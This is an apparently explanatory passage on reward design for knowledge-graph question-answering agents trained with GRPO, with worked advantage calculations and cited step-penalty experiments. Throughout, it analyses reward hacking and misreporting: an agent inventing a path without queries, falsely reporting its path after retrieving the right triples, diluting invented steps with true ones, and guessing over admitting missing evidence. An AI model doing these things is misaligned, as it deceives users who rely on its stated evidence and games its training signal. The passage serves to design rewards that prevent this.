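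The reward gives no credit for some good evidence. Sun and colleagues note that the gold triples are sufficient for an answer, but other sets of triples may also support it. If the graph also contained (Springfield, capital_of, Illinois), an agent that retrieved it instead of the has_capital triple would have full support for its answer but a coverage of only 1/2. A list of inverse relations would fix this case. For other alternatives, the program could run several acceptable versions of the formal query on the retrieved triples and give full marks if any returns the answer.

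### The invented path under a coverage reward

Counting retrieved triples changes the GRPO calculation for the Chicago question. As before, a right answer earns 1 plus coverage and a wrong answer earns 0. The invented path, Chicago → largest_city_of → Illinois → seat_of_government → Springfield, now has coverage of 0 because the agent sent no query.

| Attempt | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
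|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the real path with queries | 2 | +1.25 | +1.51 |
| Sends no query and invents the path | 1 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Stops at the country | 0 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| Stops at the county | 0 | −0.75 | −0.90 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.83, which gives the last column. The honest attempt has a much higher advantage than the invented one, whereas a reward for naming entities gave both the same advantage. But the invented path's advantage is still positive, so training makes it more likely.

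FoG's own formula gives almost the same result. If the other three attempts send the expected queries, the answer turn in the attempt with the invented path scores 0.7 for the answer and 0.5 for a valid action. The average over all 14 turns is 1.01, and that attempt's advantage is about +0.33.

Subtracting a penalty $p$ from the invented attempt changes its difference from the average to

$$(1 - p) - \frac{2 + (1 - p) + 0 + 0}{4} = \frac{1 - 3p}{4},$$

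which is negative when $p$ is greater than 1/3. With a penalty of 0.5, for instance, the advantage is about −0.15.

The threshold depends on the other attempts. If none of them finds the right answer, the rewards are $1-p$, 0, 0 and 0, and the invented path has a positive advantage as long as the penalty is below 1. The other attempts are most likely to all fail with hard questions and weak agents, which is another reason to teach querying first. A penalty above 1 also makes an invented path to the right answer score worse than an honest failure, which seems right for an agent whose paths people rely on.

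A trainer could instead reward the answer only if the retrieved triples support it. The rewards would then be 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the invented path would have an advantage of −0.58 even without a penalty for inventing it. However, a weak agent would receive even fewer rewards early in training.

Neither coverage nor this condition depends on the explanation, so an agent can retrieve both gold triples, collect the full reward, and then falsely report that its path went through North Illinois. Only a penalty on what the agent writes can discourage this.

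### Penalizing steps the graph doesn't contain

*Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a penalty on small artificial graphs. The model gets the whole graph in its prompt and must determine whether two nodes are connected or find the shortest path between them. A program rebuilds the graph and checks every step of the model's reasoning. A correct step scores 0.05, and a step that names a nonexistent node or edge scores −2. The program averages the step scores, then adds 1 for a right answer and a small bonus for the format.

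They compared this with a reward based only on the solution, using GRPO in both cases:

| Model and starting point | Accuracy with the solution reward | Accuracy with the step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, after worked examples | 80.5% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no worked examples | 81.7% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after worked examples | 59.2% | 93.5% |

The gain was largest on shortest paths, where Llama's accuracy after worked examples was 24.2% with the solution reward and 93.2% with the step reward. Part of this gain may be luck, because Zhang and colleagues describe training with Llama as volatile and used early checkpoints for some runs.

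The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the step reward also gives points for correct steps and, according to the published pseudocode, both rewards subtract 2 points if the final shortest path includes a nonexistent edge. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy but not how many invented edges remained after training.

The benefit also didn't carry over reliably to more realistic tasks. In Knowledge Crosswords, a model fills in missing entities so that several facts hold at once. Without worked examples, Qwen scored 49.2% with the step reward and 52.3% with the solution reward, and Llama scored 50.9% and 50.6%. The models had no graph to read in this task, and training could have taught them to copy edges accurately without teaching them any new facts.

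Zhang and colleagues also split yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA into single steps and asked each step separately. Before training, Qwen got at least one step wrong for 54% of the questions it had answered correctly. The share was still 54% for the best model after reinforcement learning. That model's accuracy matches that of the run with the solution reward, so this result is further evidence about rewarding answers and not a test of the penalty.

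Averaging the step scores weakens the penalty. If one step in four is invented, the average is (3 × 0.05 − 2)/4, or about −0.46. With a right answer, the total is still 0.54 before the format bonus, while an attempt with perfect steps and a wrong answer scores 0.05. If one step in twenty is invented, the average is only −0.05, so a model could dilute the penalty for an invented step by adding true ones. On the Chicago question, a single invented step among six or more would lower the reward by no more than about 1/3, too little to make the attempt's advantage negative. Applying the full penalty once to any path with an invented step avoids this.

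A knowledge-graph agent needs two further rules. It has to state its path in a fixed format so that the program can find the claims and look them up. An answer without a path must also not receive a higher reward than an answer with a real one, or the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving out the path. The program can then check every attempt with the same lookup an audit uses, including the tolerance for aliases and inverse relations. False alarms do more harm in training than in an audit because they teach the agent to avoid correct statements, as well as distorting the statistics.

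### When the graph lacks the evidence

A penalty for triples that aren't in the graph can apply to true statements. The small graph doesn't link Cook County to Illinois, so an agent that mentions the link would get the same penalty as one that invents North Illinois.

The fairest solution is to apply the penalty only to claims the agent attributes to the graph. The agent could then escape the penalty by labeling everything as its own knowledge, but it would earn no coverage reward, and the user would at least see the label.

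Questions are harder to handle when the evidence is missing altogether. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may fail when this happens, and suggest that a future version could detect the gap and search elsewhere. Xu and colleagues assume that the graph always contains the answer. GraphWalker and KBQA-R1 make the problem worse by keeping only example runs that found the right answer. The agent is therefore never shown a run in which it searched properly, found nothing and admitted it.

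Rewarding only correct answers further discourages agents from abstaining. A guess with probability $q$ of being right has an expected reward of $q$, while "the graph doesn't contain this" gets 0, so the agent should always guess. If the trainer gives a reward of $a$ for abstaining, abstaining is better whenever $a$ is greater than $q$, but this applies to answerable questions too. With $a = 0.5$, an agent that solves 40% of its questions would get more reward by abstaining on every question without searching.

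The trainer therefore needs to know which questions the graph can't answer, and can create some from questions built with their evidence. For the Chicago question, the trainer can remove (Illinois, has_capital, Springfield) and any inverse triple from the training copy of the graph, then run the formal query again. If the query no longer returns Springfield, the correct response is that the graph lacks the capital. To keep the agent from abstaining without looking, the trainer can reward this response only if the agent retrieved the remaining gold triple and asked for the relations that leave Illinois. Sun and colleagues didn't try this, and it could still make an agent too cautious, so a trainer should measure how often the agent abstains on both the damaged and the intact graph.

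An agent can abstain and still give a useful answer. On the damaged graph, it could report that the graph places Chicago in Illinois but lists no capital for Illinois, and then offer Springfield as an answer that didn't come from the graph. If the reward scores the account of the graph separately from the answer, the agent loses no reward by reporting truthfully where each part came from.
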